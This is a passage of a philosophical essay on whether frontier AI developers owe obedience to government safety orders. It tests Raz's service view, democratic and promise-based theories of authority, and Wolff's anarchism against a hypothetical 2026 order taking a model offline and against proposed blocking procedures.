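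Even with better testing, a regulator and a developer might agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about how much risk to strangers is acceptable for a given benefit to users. Raz assumes that there is a right answer, even if neither knows it, but without some agreement on what it looks like, nobody can check which of them gets closer to it more often. Raz's test is therefore easiest to apply to the worst dangers, such as weapons that could kill thousands of people, because almost everyone agrees about what a developer ought to prevent.

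Sometimes deciding for oneself matters more than deciding well, so Raz added an independence condition, under which an authority can bind people only on matters where "it is better to conform to reason than to decide for oneself". A directive setting a release date easily meets this condition, since little of value depends on a company's choosing its own. A directive about which political causes the engineers may support in their free time would probably fail it, even if the regulator had excellent political judgement.

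The subject must also be able to tell that the authority is better placed. McBride (2011), in *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority*, finds this requirement in Raz's later work. A body could issue exactly the directives that a perfectly informed person would issue and still lack authority if its subjects had no way of knowing how reliable it was. A secret committee of brilliant virologists, for example, could not bind a developer that had never heard of its work. Patients who cannot read a scan can still know from an oncologist's training and record that she understands it better than they do. Similarly, a regulator need not hand over all its evidence, but it must give developers comparable grounds for trusting its judgment.

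### Where a safety regulator might do better

In *The Morality of Freedom*, Raz lists five common ways an authority can do better than the people it directs. The most obvious is that it may know more. A safety regulator may have classified intelligence about who is trying to misuse a model, and it may see incident reports from every developer, while each developer sees only its own. But the developer has usually spent months testing the model. The regulator's claim to know more is therefore stronger for outside threats than for the model's behavior.

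An authority may also have a steadier will. Hershovitz imagines a doctor, Dave, who is ill and too emotionally involved to choose his own medicine well. His colleague Eboo can be a legitimate authority for Dave about which medicine to take, even though Dave knows slightly more about the illness. A developer facing a launch date and a close rival is in something like Dave's position. This may be the most promising basis for a safety regulator's authority, because the regulator doesn't need to know more than the company. But the regulator's officials have to be free of comparable temptations, and some officials want to avoid blame or please a president.

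Deciding for oneself also takes time and money. A small company that adapts someone else's model might spend more on working out how long to keep its test records than the answer is worth, so it does better to follow the regulator's rule. Frontier developers have whole teams for such questions and save less by deferring, so these savings give a regulator little authority over their largest decisions.

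An authority can sometimes achieve what its subjects have reason to want but can't achieve separately. For example, each developer might be willing to test for longer if its rivals did the same. A regulator can solve this problem without special knowledge, as long as each firm can expect the others to obey.

In Raz's remaining case, trying directly to do the right thing makes success less likely, just as trying hard to fall asleep often keeps people awake. A developer that decides before each launch how much caution the model deserves does so when the pressure to release is greatest, and most of the people it consults have spent a year on the model. It may get closer to the right amount of caution by following a fixed rule than by deciding afresh each time. The company could write that rule itself, but it could also repeal it just before a launch.

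### Authority over one firm and not another

On Raz's view, a regulator's authority can vary by firm and by question, because the regulator may be better placed than only some firms, and only on some questions. He observes that an expert pharmacologist may not be under the government's authority about the safety of drugs, although most people are. Similarly, a villager who has lived beside a river all his life may not be under the government's authority about navigating it. Presumably each should still obey the rules on the other's subject.

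The same letter could therefore bind a developer on one point and not on another. In June, Anthropic could plausibly claim to understand its own classifiers better than the Commerce Department did, but not to know better than the department which foreign customers worked for an intelligence service.

Raz accepts that governments generally claim more authority than they have, and a safety statute applies to every firm above its threshold, with no exemption for the well informed. *Legitimate Authority and Raz* (Coke, 2018) discusses the worry that this gap between claimed and actual authority leads to "piecemeal noncompliance", with people obeying the law only where it serves the reasons that apply to them. The worry seems especially serious for frontier developers. They employ many of the leading experts on their own models, so they will tend to see themselves as exempt, like the pharmacologist.

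However, the test is whether a developer would really do better alone, so it doesn't escape a regulator's authority just by thinking it knows better. The comparison with the pharmacologist is also too favorable to the developer if we imagine her choosing medicine for herself. Suppose she owned a drug company and was deciding whether to sell a new drug to the public. She would know just as much, but there would be more reason to doubt her impartiality. She might also have reasons to obey that are unrelated to her expertise. If people who knew less followed her example and ignored the rules, she would have to take the harm to them into account.

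A company might try to escape a regulator's authority by dividing questions into narrower and narrower areas. Raz allows some of this, since a regulator lacks authority over a company in any area where the company has information showing that the regulator does worse than it does. "False alarms from our own classifiers" could be such an area, because the company can recognise in advance which orders fall into it. The company couldn't do the same with "orders that are mistaken", because it would have to redo the regulator's work every time to find out which orders belonged there, and would then be back to judging for itself.

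### Why the order replaces the company's own weighing

The pre-emption thesis is the most controversial part of the theory. Many people would accept that a regulator's order gives a developer a strong reason to obey. Raz adds that the order replaces some of the reasons the developer would otherwise weigh, namely those, both for and against, that the regulator was in a position to consider. An order to hold a model for sixty days replaces the company's own estimates of the danger and of what the delay will cost.

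When a reason is displaced, people can still think about it, but they should not act on it. Hershovitz's example is a baseball commissioner who supports the Milwaukee Brewers. His office gives him a reason not to act on this loyalty. He may still think about the team all day, and he may even make a ruling that helps it, so long as he doesn't make the ruling out of loyalty.

The shorter of Raz's two arguments for pre-emption is about double counting. If the regulator chose sixty days because of the risk of misuse, a company that adds the order to its own estimate of that risk counts the risk twice.

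The longer argument is about accuracy, and an invented example illustrates it. A junior doctor and a consultant separately decide which of 100 patients need an operation. The junior gets 20 wrong and the consultant gets 10 wrong, including 2 patients they both get wrong. They therefore disagree about 26 patients, and the consultant is right about 18 of these. If the junior always follows the consultant, she makes 10 mistakes. Suppose instead that she gives the consultant's opinion a lot of weight but still prefers her own in half of the disagreements. If she can't tell which disagreements she is right about, she can expect to be wrong in 9 of the 13 cases where she follows her own judgment and in 4 of the 13 where she follows the consultant. With the 2 shared mistakes, that makes 15, which is 5 fewer than she would make alone but 5 more than if she always followed the consultant.

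The argument depends on her not being able to tell when to trust her own judgment. Suppose she overrides the consultant only in the 4 cases where she is very sure, and is right in 3 of them. She then makes 8 mistakes, fewer than the consultant. For someone whose confidence is a good guide to her accuracy, partial deference can be better than complete deference.

Himma (2007), in *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me …*, builds an objection on this possibility. He considers a patient whose doctor tells her to eat more vegetables. The doctor knows more, so the patient would be foolish to ignore her. But if the patient can get the benefit by giving the doctor's opinion great weight, she has no reason to give up her own judgement as well, because acting on one's own assessment has some value. Himma concludes that another person's greater wisdom normally justifies treating her directives like good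 advice. He points out that many people with cancer already check what their doctors say against recent research.

Himma allows for exceptions. When the gap in knowledge is large, second-guessing the expert can lead to a disastrous mistake, so it may be rational to treat what she says as pre-emptive. He is inclined to think that people are seldom competent to second-guess an authority, though he calls this an empirical question. His view is therefore closer to Raz's than it seems. Both would have the junior doctor follow the consultant if the junior doctor's confidence in her own judgment were no sign that she was right. They disagree about how often people are in that position.

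For an AI developer, Himma's objection is weaker in one way and stronger in another. Part of his case is that nobody has a greater interest in a person's doing well than that person. That is sensible about what someone eats, but a developer does not have the greatest interest in the safety of strangers. A company also loses little of value when it gives up its own judgement. Himma would not accept that these differences rescue the normal justification thesis, because he argues that it also fails as a moral principle. The objection is stronger because frontier developers, unlike ignorant patients, may sometimes have excellent evidence that a particular order rests on a faulty test. We have to find out from their behaviour whether they can reliably pick out those orders when they also want to launch the model.

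*Against Deference to Authority* makes a different criticism. It accepts that people should follow legitimate law but denies that they need pre-emptive reasons to do so. It argues that a habit of obeying does better by Raz's own standard, because habits are quick and can reduce the influence of bias. In a company, the equivalent might be a release system that automatically freezes a model when the regulator orders it. The launch team would not need to set aside its reasons for releasing the model, because the freeze would not depend on them. This seems a practical way of getting what Raz wants, but the company would still need something like his test to decide which bodies can trigger the freeze.

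The legal philosopher Donald Regan goes further than Himma. Much as Hurd does, he argues in "Authority and Value" (1989) that directives only indicate reasons that already exist, as a smoke alarm indicates a fire. Someone who hears the alarm should normally leave the building without looking for the fire. But if she can see that the smoke is coming from her toast, she may stay. Regan grants that a directive can also change the facts. If an order leads other developers to hold back their models, a developer may have a new reason to hold back its own.

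In most cases Regan and Raz would give a developer the same advice. Regan treats an order as an indicator of what the developer should do, and a reliable indicator deserves nearly automatic obedience. They disagree when the developer finds good evidence that the order is wrong. For Regan, the order then counts for less, and with enough evidence the company may release the model. Raz would have the company take the evidence to the regulator and keep the model offline in the meantime, unless the mistake was so clear that the company could see it without reconsidering the whole question. Regan's advice is better for a company that can tell when an order is mistaken, but Raz's is safer for one that badly wants to release, because it will be inclined to think the order is mistaken.

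### Expertise without a right to command

So far the argument has been about whether a developer would do well to follow a regulator. The philosopher Stephen Darwall thinks that answering this question cannot establish authority. In a counterexample that McBride reports, Darwall imagines that he would save better for retirement if he simply followed a financial expert's instructions. He would be wise to follow them, but she would have no right to his obedience, and he would not wrong her by ignoring them. If Darwall is right, the case meets Raz's test even though the expert has no authority over him.

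Similarly, a rival's safety team might be so much better than an AI developer's own at judging biological risks that the developer would do better to obey it. Few people would conclude that the rival has the right to give the developer orders.

Raz agreed in 2010 that the financial expert has no practical authority, but denied that this refutes his view. He argued that she is instead an authority on what to believe. Once Darwall hears which fund she recommends, he should believe it is the best one. If he does, she no longer knows better than he does which fund to choose, and he gains nothing more by treating her recommendation as an order. The normal justification thesis therefore isn't satisfied. Raz suggested more generally that it is not satisfied when the only reason to think an instruction correct is that it expresses an expert's opinion.

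Applied to a safety regulator, this reply suggests that an instruction to withhold a model because government testers think it dangerous is only an expert's opinion. If the developer believes the testers, its own duties to the public already require it to withhold the model, and the instruction adds nothing. The reply also weakens the argument from accuracy, because the junior doctor could get down to 10 mistakes by believing the consultant, without owing her any obedience.

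Raz's view applies less clearly to a developer that ought to believe the regulator but doesn't. Such a developer would still do better by obeying, so the regulator would seem, oddly, to have authority over stubborn firms but not open-minded ones.

Raz allows for two kinds of directive that do more than pass on an opinion. One solves a coordination problem, such as which side of the road to drive on. The other makes a vague boundary definite. Developers plausibly have a duty to report dangerous incidents promptly, but no expert could discover that "promptly" means 15 days, as in California, or 72 hours, as in New York. Either figure would do, and a developer in California has a reason to treat 15 days as the limit because the legislature chose it.

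Raz's reply doesn't seem to rule out steadiness of will either. A company's managers might fully believe that a model is dangerous and still release it because a competitor is about to release something similar. An expert's opinion can't help them, since they already share it. They may need to treat the question as closed, and an order can let them do that. Under the service view, a regulator therefore has a weaker claim to authority when it relies on expertise alone than when it can also show that its orders correct a firm's bias, set a definite limit or make firms act together.

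None of this yet explains why a developer would owe the regulator anything. However, the reasons in the test are mostly duties to other people. Darwall would merely be imprudent to ignore the expert, since his retirement is his own business. But if following a regulator is the most reliable way for a developer to avoid wrongly endangering strangers, a developer that ignores the regulator fails in its duty to those strangers. That is enough to make a directive binding. Still, the developer owes this duty to the strangers, so anyone who thinks authority must include a right to be obeyed will ask why this particular regulator has that right.

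### The missing procedure

Hershovitz thinks the normal justification thesis fails for political authorities in particular, because it does not capture what makes a democratic authority legitimate. Under the thesis, a body's legitimacy depends on how well people do by following its directives, and not directly on how the body gained its position or whether the people it directs had any say.

Suppose two bodies both claim the power to order AI models offline. One is an agency that a legislature created, with hearings and appeals. The other is a panel that a few wealthy investors appointed, and it answers to nobody. If the panel's judgement is slightly better, the service view appears to favour the panel. Most people would object, even after seeing the panel's record.

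Procedure matters to Raz insofar as it bears on an agency's reliability. An agency that hears the developer before it decides will probably make fewer mistakes, and one that publishes its methods lets developers see how reliable it is. Those who side with Hershovitz will object that a fair procedure would give people a reason to obey even if it made the decisions no better.

A defender of Raz could answer that everyone has a reason to respect fair collective decisions, and that the test counts this reason along with the others. A developer that defied an elected government's agency would then be following its reasons less well, even if it was right about the model. This answer brings the test into line with most people's view of the panel, but it assumes that there is a reason to respect fair procedures, which is what needed explaining and what the test can't show. Hershovitz considers an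 attempt to rescue the thesis and concludes that the attempt fails.

The objection is strongest where a regulator and a developer disagree about values. On a factual question, such as whether a model can help an amateur grow a virus, one of them is closer to the truth, and it makes sense to prefer the body that is more often right. A record of accuracy helps much less when they disagree about how many useful answers a model should refuse in order to prevent one dangerous answer, and it then matters more who is entitled to decide.

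### What would settle the case of 12 June

Under the service view, whether the Commerce Department's letter bound Anthropic depends on several facts, some of which are not public.

The department's real grounds determine whether its order satisfies the dependence thesis. Anthropic already had reason to keep a powerful hacking tool away from hostile intelligence services, so an order on that ground satisfies the thesis. If the suspicion of a personal motive were true, the order would not satisfy it. A single order given for a bad reason might still have been a good one to follow, but a department that often acted this way would soon fail the normal justification thesis too.

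Whether the department had authority also depends on which question it was answering. Anthropic was probably better placed to judge whether Amazon's jailbreak gave attackers anything new, but the government may have known more about whether a Chinese-linked group was already using it. If the second question was the relevant one, the department might have had authority on 12 June even though the company understood the jailbreak better.

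The department had never before ordered an AI model offline, so we can't compare it with Anthropic on their records. The comparison has to rest on how each reaches decisions and what might distort those decisions. Anthropic had a popular product to protect, and some of the companies that had called the officials may have had commercial reasons for doing so.

The government seems to have been weakest on Raz's requirement that the subject be able to tell that the authority is better placed to judge. Anthropic knew that the United States has intelligence services, but it had heard only verbal evidence of a jailbreak and, by its own account, no details of the wider concern. The department could have shown the evidence to Anthropic staff with security clearances, or had its testers explain what they had found, without publishing anything secret.

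How much this counts against the letter may depend on how long the order lasted. In an emergency, a developer that obeys first and asks for the evidence afterwards will probably do better over the years than one that demands it first, because a few days offline usually do much less harm than the attack the order might prevent. Obeying without evidence makes less sense with each day that the government could explain itself and does not. On the service view, then, the letter might have bound Anthropic over the first weekend but no longer by the end of June.

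## Views that rest authority on democratic procedure or on the developer's own commitments

Raz's test would give the same result for the letter of 12 June if an equally reliable private institute had sent it. Many philosophers think this leaves out the most important fact about a government's order, which is that it comes from people the public chose and can remove. Others think a developer is bound mainly by what it has agreed to.

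### Why a fair decision might bind people who disagree with it

Thomas Christiano, in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), starts from the fact that people who live together need common rules and disagree about what those rules should be. Everyone's judgement is fallible and tends to favour their own interests, even when they are sincere. If one group imposed its view, the others would have good reason to fear that their interests counted for less. Giving everyone an equal say settles the question and lets each person see that the others are treating her as an equal. Christiano concludes that each person owes it to her fellow citizens to obey the result, because ignoring it would put her own judgement above theirs and so treat them as inferiors.

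Unlike the service view, the democratic view explains who has a right to the developer's obedience. A developer that released its model during a sixty-day hold would wrong the citizens whose legislature set up the regulator, even if its engineers were right about the test and the model did no harm.

David Estlund accepts that some people know much more than others about what a government should do. In *Democratic Authority* (2008) he denies that this gives them any right to rule, and imagines saying to such a person, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He thinks authority needs a justification acceptable from every reasonable point of view. No choice of experts would meet that standard, because any group may have undetected biases. But Estlund also thinks fairness is not enough, since a coin toss is fair and nobody would want to set safety rules with one. On his view, democracy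 has authority because reasonable people can agree that it does better than chance. He compares it to a jury trial, whose verdict binds the jailer even when the jury is mistaken.

Estlund's question applies to both sides of a dispute over a model. The company's engineers understand the model and the government's scientists have better intelligence, but neither kind of knowledge makes its holders the boss.

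Daniel Viehoff, in "Democratic Equality and Political Authority" (2014), argues that the usual arguments from equality fail and offers one that draws on friendship. Friends who disagree about a shared plan don't let the richer one use his money to get his way, and setting such advantages aside is part of what makes them equals. Citizens can do something similar by obeying the results of a procedure that gives each an equal say, because the strongest party then doesn't settle the common rules. If Viehoff is right, the argument is especially strong for frontier developers, which have money, computing power and knowledge that hardly anyone else has. A developer that obeyed only the directives it found convincing would be using those advantages to decide what everyone else had to live with.

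All three arguments concern people who share political institutions, but a model can endanger people in other countries. A Canadian put at risk by a released model has no vote in the United States and no say in the company. An American regulator's approval therefore can't settle what the developer owes her, even if it settles what the developer owes Americans.

### How much danger the public should bear

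The democratic view is most useful where the service view had trouble, when a developer and a regulator agree on the facts but not on how much risk is acceptable. Suppose both believe that releasing a model would help hospitals find flaws in their software, but would also add a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 1,000 people. That is an average of one death every ten years. The developer's engineers may have worked out the probability themselves, but their training doesn't equip them to judge whether strangers should have to live with it. The average doesn't settle whether the risk is acceptable either, since many people would accept one accidental death a decade and still refuse a small chance of a massacre.

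In *The Rule of the Many* (1996), Christiano proposed a division of labour in which citizens choose the aims of their society, and legislators, officials and experts work out how to achieve them. Under this division, a legislature would decide how much danger the public should bear, and engineers would advise on whether a model exceeds that level.

In practice the two jobs are hard to separate. A tester who counts three successful jailbreaks in a thousand attempts as a pass has decided how much risk to tolerate. Officials make such choices as often as companies do, so the democratic argument supports a regulator's limits only if the public can find out what those limits are and get them changed.

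In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. Critics cited in Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) objected that this threshold would let technology firms dictate acceptable body counts.

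The objection is fair to the extent that a company proposed the number. It would be much weaker if Congress debated and adopted the number, because elected representatives would then have chosen it. California's legislature has already used similar figures, but to define the risks that developers must manage and report on. Making them the minimum for stopping a model is a separate and more consequential choice.

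In September a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and Consumer Reports urged the Senate to let government set binding safety standards rather than leave them to companies. The coalition argued mostly that the companies had repeatedly broken the public's trust. A democratic theorist would reach the same conclusion even if the companies had an excellent record.

### From the legislature to a single order

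Citizens elect a legislature, which passes a statute giving an agency certain powers. The agency adopts standards, and an official applies them by ordering one company to withhold a model. The order has the citizens' authority only if the official is carrying out something their representatives decided.

That connection is weak when the statute is vague. In 2018 Congress voted to control exports of sensitive technology, but it did not vote on whether a foreigner may use a model that runs on American computers. New legislation could have the same problem. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Senate negotiators want to impose a duty of care on AI firms and let the government block unsafe models. If a statute did not define "unsafe", an official would decide how much danger the public should bear.

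Legislators can't avoid this entirely by being more specific, because some of the methods they would need to specify don't exist. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this criticism of OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules. The blueprint's main requirements, including severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits, depend on methods that nobody has yet developed. If Congress made these requirements compulsory now, officials or auditors would later have to decide what counts as passing. Legislators can still name the harms to prevent, specify who has to prove what, and make the agency publish its standards for comment.

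Secret standards weaken the connection further. In August, Senator Mark Warner and four Democratic colleagues complained about the administration's "opaque standards" for judging whether a model threatens national security (Sen. Warner's office, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Lazar argues for a publicity requirement, under which reasonably competent members of the community must be able to work out whether they are being governed legitimately and with proper authority. He applies this to governing by computer systems, but it fits an agency at least as well. The requirement allows some secrecy. For example, a regulator could publish a rule against models that greatly help amateurs make a dangerous virus while keeping its test questions classified.

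Similarly, when an official gives no reasons, citizens cannot tell whether he is applying the statute or pursuing a grudge. Rasser thinks an objective observer could reasonably have suspected a grudge in June. Appeal to a court also helps to keep officials within the limits the legislature set. Congress itself exempted export controls from ordinary court review, so the lack of an appeal has a democratic origin. Still, with so little review, it is harder to find out whether the Commerce Department did what Congress had authorised.

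An order can keep some authority despite these faults. A clear statute and a published standard might give it considerable force even if the official's explanation is poor. The letter of 12 June had neither a clear statute nor specific reasons behind it, so on the democratic view its claim to obedience was weak even if its technical concern was sound.

An executive order or a message from a task force has a weaker claim to authority than a statute. Citizens elect the president to an office with limited powers, which do not normally include making new law for private companies. That limit applies even if, as a supporter could say, he is the only official for whom the whole country votes. He can also issue or revoke an executive order alone, whereas in a legislature the losing side's representatives can debate a bill, amend it and vote against it. If a statute gives the president power to direct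 developers, his directive can draw on that statute's authority. No such statute supported the task force's October message on reporting and fixing incidents.

Early access to models illustrates the difference. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* compares the voluntary thirty days of early access in Executive Order 14409 with Warner's proposed Secure AI Act, which would make developers give the National Security Agency access at least 21 days before release. The bill would not require government approval or compel a company to fix anything. If Congress passed it, developers would be obliged to give the agency this access, whereas they are obliged to provide the executive order's thirty days only if they have promised to.

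### When a fair procedure produces a dangerous order

The democratic view is hardest to defend when an elected legislature makes a serious mistake. Suppose legislators worried about monopoly hold proper hearings and then order every developer to publish the weights of its models within ninety days. One developer believes its newest model would help amateurs make a dangerous virus once someone removed its safeguards. Nobody could recall the weights after publication.

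Christiano does limit democratic authority. He holds that a legislature has no authority when it publicly denies some citizens' equal standing, for example by taking away their vote or basic liberties. But the law in this example exposes everyone equally to the danger, so his limits don't obviously apply. He would have to say that the developer has a duty to obey, but a stronger duty not to help cause an epidemic.

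In "On Following Orders in an Unjust War" (2007), Estlund argues that a soldier can have a duty to fight even in an unjust war, so long as the political process that sent him took proper care over whether the war was just. By the same reasoning, a developer's reason to defer to legislators depends partly on whether they looked into the danger of a virus. A developer has reason to defer if they heard the evidence and found it unconvincing, as a jailer does when he disagrees with the jury, but has much less reason if nobody raised the subject.

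Even then, a developer can refuse in better and worse ways. It could tell the legislature what it had found, ask a court for a delay, and refuse openly if both failed. Unlike quietly publishing a crippled version of the weights, this would treat other citizens as people the developer has to persuade.

Most safety directives don't create this difficulty, because they require a developer to hold something back. Obeying a mistaken order to wait usually wastes time and money, whereas obeying a mistaken order to publish could mean helping to cause a disaster. The objection is therefore strong against a duty to obey every fair decision about AI, but it gives a developer little reason to resist an ordinary sixty-day hold.

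### What a developer takes on when it makes a pledge

On the commitment view, a developer's duty to follow safety directives comes from its own promises. This view suits philosophers like Simmons, who base authority on consent. Like an order, a promise creates a duty that doesn't depend on the merits of the act. The companies that agreed in December to hire outside auditors by the end of the month must do so even if they come to think auditors are a waste of money.

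How much a developer commits to depends on the document it signs. An accord with a deadline creates a definite duty, as does a code of practice with specific terms. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the European Union's code for general-purpose models in 2025, and Meta refused. The code is a way of showing compliance with the AI Act, so the signatories added a commitment to the legal duties that all four companies have.

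A published safety framework is harder to classify. It sets out the tests a company will run and what it will do if a model crosses certain limits, but companies usually keep the right to revise it. "We will not release a model above this limit" sounds like a promise, but if the company can change the limit the day before a launch, it has committed to little more than announcing the change.

A statute can require developers to follow their frameworks, as California's SB 53 does. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said that the law would formalise what it and many other developers already did. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, New York also requires published frameworks, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds the same emphasis in bills from Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts. Under such a law, a company still decides much of what its framework says, so a careful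 developer that writes a demanding framework may end up with stricter duties than a careless rival that writes a vague one.

It also matters to whom a developer owes the duty, because that person can release the developer from it. If the companies made their December promises only to the president, he could excuse them, perhaps in return for a favour. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, however, argues in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that promises bind because they deliberately give other people an assurance those people want. His account suggests that companies that advertise a safety pledge to calm public fears owe the public what they pledged, so the president's permission would not be enough to release them.

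Some of these pledges came from companies that had just seen the government take a competitor's models offline. Pressure alone doesn't void a promise, since people often settle lawsuits under pressure and still have to honor the settlement. In a 2007 paper on duress, Owens argues that a promise is invalid when the person who receives it wrongs the promisor by extracting it. A regulator that says it will open a lawful investigation unless a company repairs a safeguard does not wrong the company, and the resulting promise binds. An official who extracts a promise by threatening to misuse export controls is closer to a robber, and the company would not wrong him by breaking it.

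The public is in a different position because it threatened nobody and may have relied on the pledge. A company that thought its pledge was invalid should at least say so promptly and not keep taking credit for it.

Even a valid promise to meet a standard is not a promise to obey whoever wrote it. A tenant who promises to be quiet after eleven has not agreed to do whatever the landlord says. Likewise, a developer that agrees to hire auditors has not agreed to withdraw a model when the White House asks it to. It would have to promise something more open-ended, such as to follow the task force's instructions on incidents. A promise to meet standards that nobody has written yet is closer to a promise to obey, because it lets someone else decide later what the company must do. But it would cover only those standards, and presumably only ones that a reasonable signatory could have expected.

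### A skilled regulator with no mandate

The commitment view has a serious gap because a promise binds only those who make it, and the developers least inclined to take care are also the least likely to make one. The gap matters most when no legislature has acted either.

Suppose a government testing centre has the world's best record of spotting dangerous models, but no statute lets it give orders. It tells a developer to take a model offline. The developer has promised the centre only access to its models. Neither the democratic view nor the commitment view gives the centre authority over the developer. On both views, the message is evidence that the model may be dangerous, and ignoring it may be reckless. But neither view requires the engineers to obey if they honestly think the centre has made a mistake.

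Estlund's own theory leaves some room for a different answer. He imagines a flight attendant trying to help the injured after a crash who tells a passenger to do as she says, but the passenger doesn't agree to take her orders. Estlund thinks this refusal is wrong and so can't free the passenger from her authority. He calls this basis for authority normative consent. If the danger is urgent and the testing centre is clearly best placed to respond, a developer that refuses its direction might still be bound by it for the same reason.

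The argument supports a directive that lasts a weekend better than one that lasts a year. The flight attendant has authority partly because there is no time to set up anything better, but a legislature with a year to act does have time. Passengers can also easily see who the flight attendant is and that the plane has crashed, while a developer may reasonably doubt whether there is an emergency at all.

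In the long run, good results don't seem to make up for a missing mandate. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, gives the example of Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about what people may post and publishes reasoned opinions. Abiri thinks such procedures can make those decisions less arbitrary but can't justify giving Meta or its board so much power over public speech. By legitimacy he means what the public accepts as rightful, so his argument is mainly about de facto authority. It still suggests that if a testing centre has no mandate, companies and the public may stop listening to it after its first unpopular decision.

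### Procedures for blocking a model

After the June order, several people proposed ways to give blocking orders a clearer mandate. They disagree mainly about who should judge the danger and whether a model should stay available in the meantime.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) sets out options for enforcement. An agency could act if a developer failed to publish the required reports, if its outside evaluator was unqualified or lacked enough time or access, or if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could then seek a fine, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. To prevent abuse, the law could require the agency to go to court and to hold equally capable models to the same standard. If a catastrophe was imminent, the agency might get a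 temporary restriction that lapsed unless a court upheld it.

Another of these safeguards would stop the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. This would protect developers from an official with a grudge, but only the developer or its evaluator could then find that a risk was significant, and voters cannot remove either of them. A democratic theorist would want the legislature to at least define "significant".

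The October draft is narrower, although Anthropic's spokesperson said it represented the framework's proposals. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and make its own case that the risk was imminent. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the outside evaluators. The court would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The department would presumably have to describe that harm to prove its case, so the omission may matter less than he suggests.

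This procedure would provide the reasons and the hearing that Anthropic did not get in June, but it would also have an unelected judge weigh lives against a product's benefits. Congress could reduce this problem by specifying how to weigh them. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the draft would let no other agency or official suspend a model, and it would override some state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting. In June, Anthropic had opposed overriding state laws unless the federal regime was at least as strong as its framework. After the criticism, it promised to rewrite that part.

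The draft's rules for evaluators are another weak point. Evaluators could certify themselves, and Bot Mutiny notes that the companies they examine could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects evaluators to compete by offering the least troublesome audits at the lowest price. Anthropic's own June framework had warned of "evaluator shopping" and suggested assigning highly rated evaluators to developers at random.

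Critics prefer the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. It would require annual independent audits. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Trahan's office, also describes emergency orders. An official would have to make a written finding and give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, and the order would expire after a fixed period. The official could act quickly but would have to state reasons that the developer and Congress could examine later.

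Rasser wants a permanent agency to review the security of AI models, with its own emergency powers, adequate funding and protections against capture, meaning control by the industry it oversees. He answers the objection that companies or politicians would capture any such agency by saying that the June episode was already close to capture, since one company's untested claim about another's product led to a worldwide shutdown. An agency could at least have tested the claim first. His reply shows that the existing arrangement was bad, but whether a new agency would be better depends on who appoints its leaders and how easily a president can dismiss them.

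These procedures would probably have treated Amazon's report differently. Under the October draft, the Commerce Department would have had to prove an imminent risk of mass casualties or enormous damage. On the public evidence, it would very likely have failed, and Fable 5 would have stayed online. Under the FRONTIER Act, an official might have suspended the model, but only after explaining the danger and letting Anthropic try to fix it.

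On the democratic view, a short suspension by an accountable agency, with published reasons and a prompt court hearing, has the better claim to obedience. Elected representatives would have decided in advance which dangers justify a suspension, and a court could correct an official who exceeded those grounds. The October draft would protect developers better against a mistaken order, but the public would bear the risk while the court decided.

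## The case for the developer's own judgement

On both the service view and the democratic view, a good enough regulator can bind a developer that disagrees with it. The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff denied that anyone can bind anyone else in this way. If he is right, a developer should treat a directive as advice about safety, or as a legal fact to manage, like a tax rate. It would consider what it can learn about the model from the order and what the consequences of disobeying would be, then decide for itself whether to comply.

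### Responsibility and the duty to obey

In *In Defense of Anarchism* (1970), Wolff argues that people who can reason about what to do have a duty to take responsibility for their actions, which means making the final decision themselves. Someone who obeys an order because it is an order lets another person make that decision. A person who decides for himself may still do what others tell him, "but not because he has been told to do it". Wolff imagines a passenger on a sinking ship where everyone is obeying the captain. The passenger may sensibly follow the captain's orders about the lifeboats, because confusion would lead to deaths. But he would follow another passenger for the same reason if everyone were obeying her instead, so he isn't acknowledging the captain's authority.

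A developer could behave like this passenger. It would hold back a model when government testers gave it good evidence, or when defying them would encourage reckless rivals to do the same, but never just because the regulator told it to. One attraction of this policy is that nobody at the company could excuse a disaster by pointing out that the regulator had approved the launch.

But a board that defers has still made a decision, and it can answer for it. It can study the regulator's record, choose the subjects on which it will defer, and have someone check each order against those limits. If the regulator's record gets worse, the board can stop deferring. Wolff would say that the board has given up some of its autonomy, as he says of a patient who puts herself in her doctor's hands, but the patient isn't irresponsible for doing so if she chose the doctor carefully.

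A developer would also find it hard to apply Wolff's argument consistently. Its head of safety expects engineers to keep a model offline when she says so, even if they think she is wrong. If obeying an order because it is an order were always an abdication, the company's own release procedure would depend on engineers abdicating too.

John Simmons reaches a similar conclusion without claiming that obedience is always wrong. In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), he examines the usual reasons for thinking that citizens owe their state obedience, and finds that none gives most people a general duty to obey. Consent would create a duty, but few people have consented, since living where one was born is not an agreement. People who accept the benefits of a shared scheme may owe something in return, but most people receive the protection of police and armies whether they want it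 or not. A duty to support just institutions would apply to every just state, so it can't explain why a Canadian should obey Canada in particular. Simmons still thinks people can have moral reasons to act as the law requires, because murder is wrong whatever the law says, and breaking even a silly law can harm people who rely on others to keep it.

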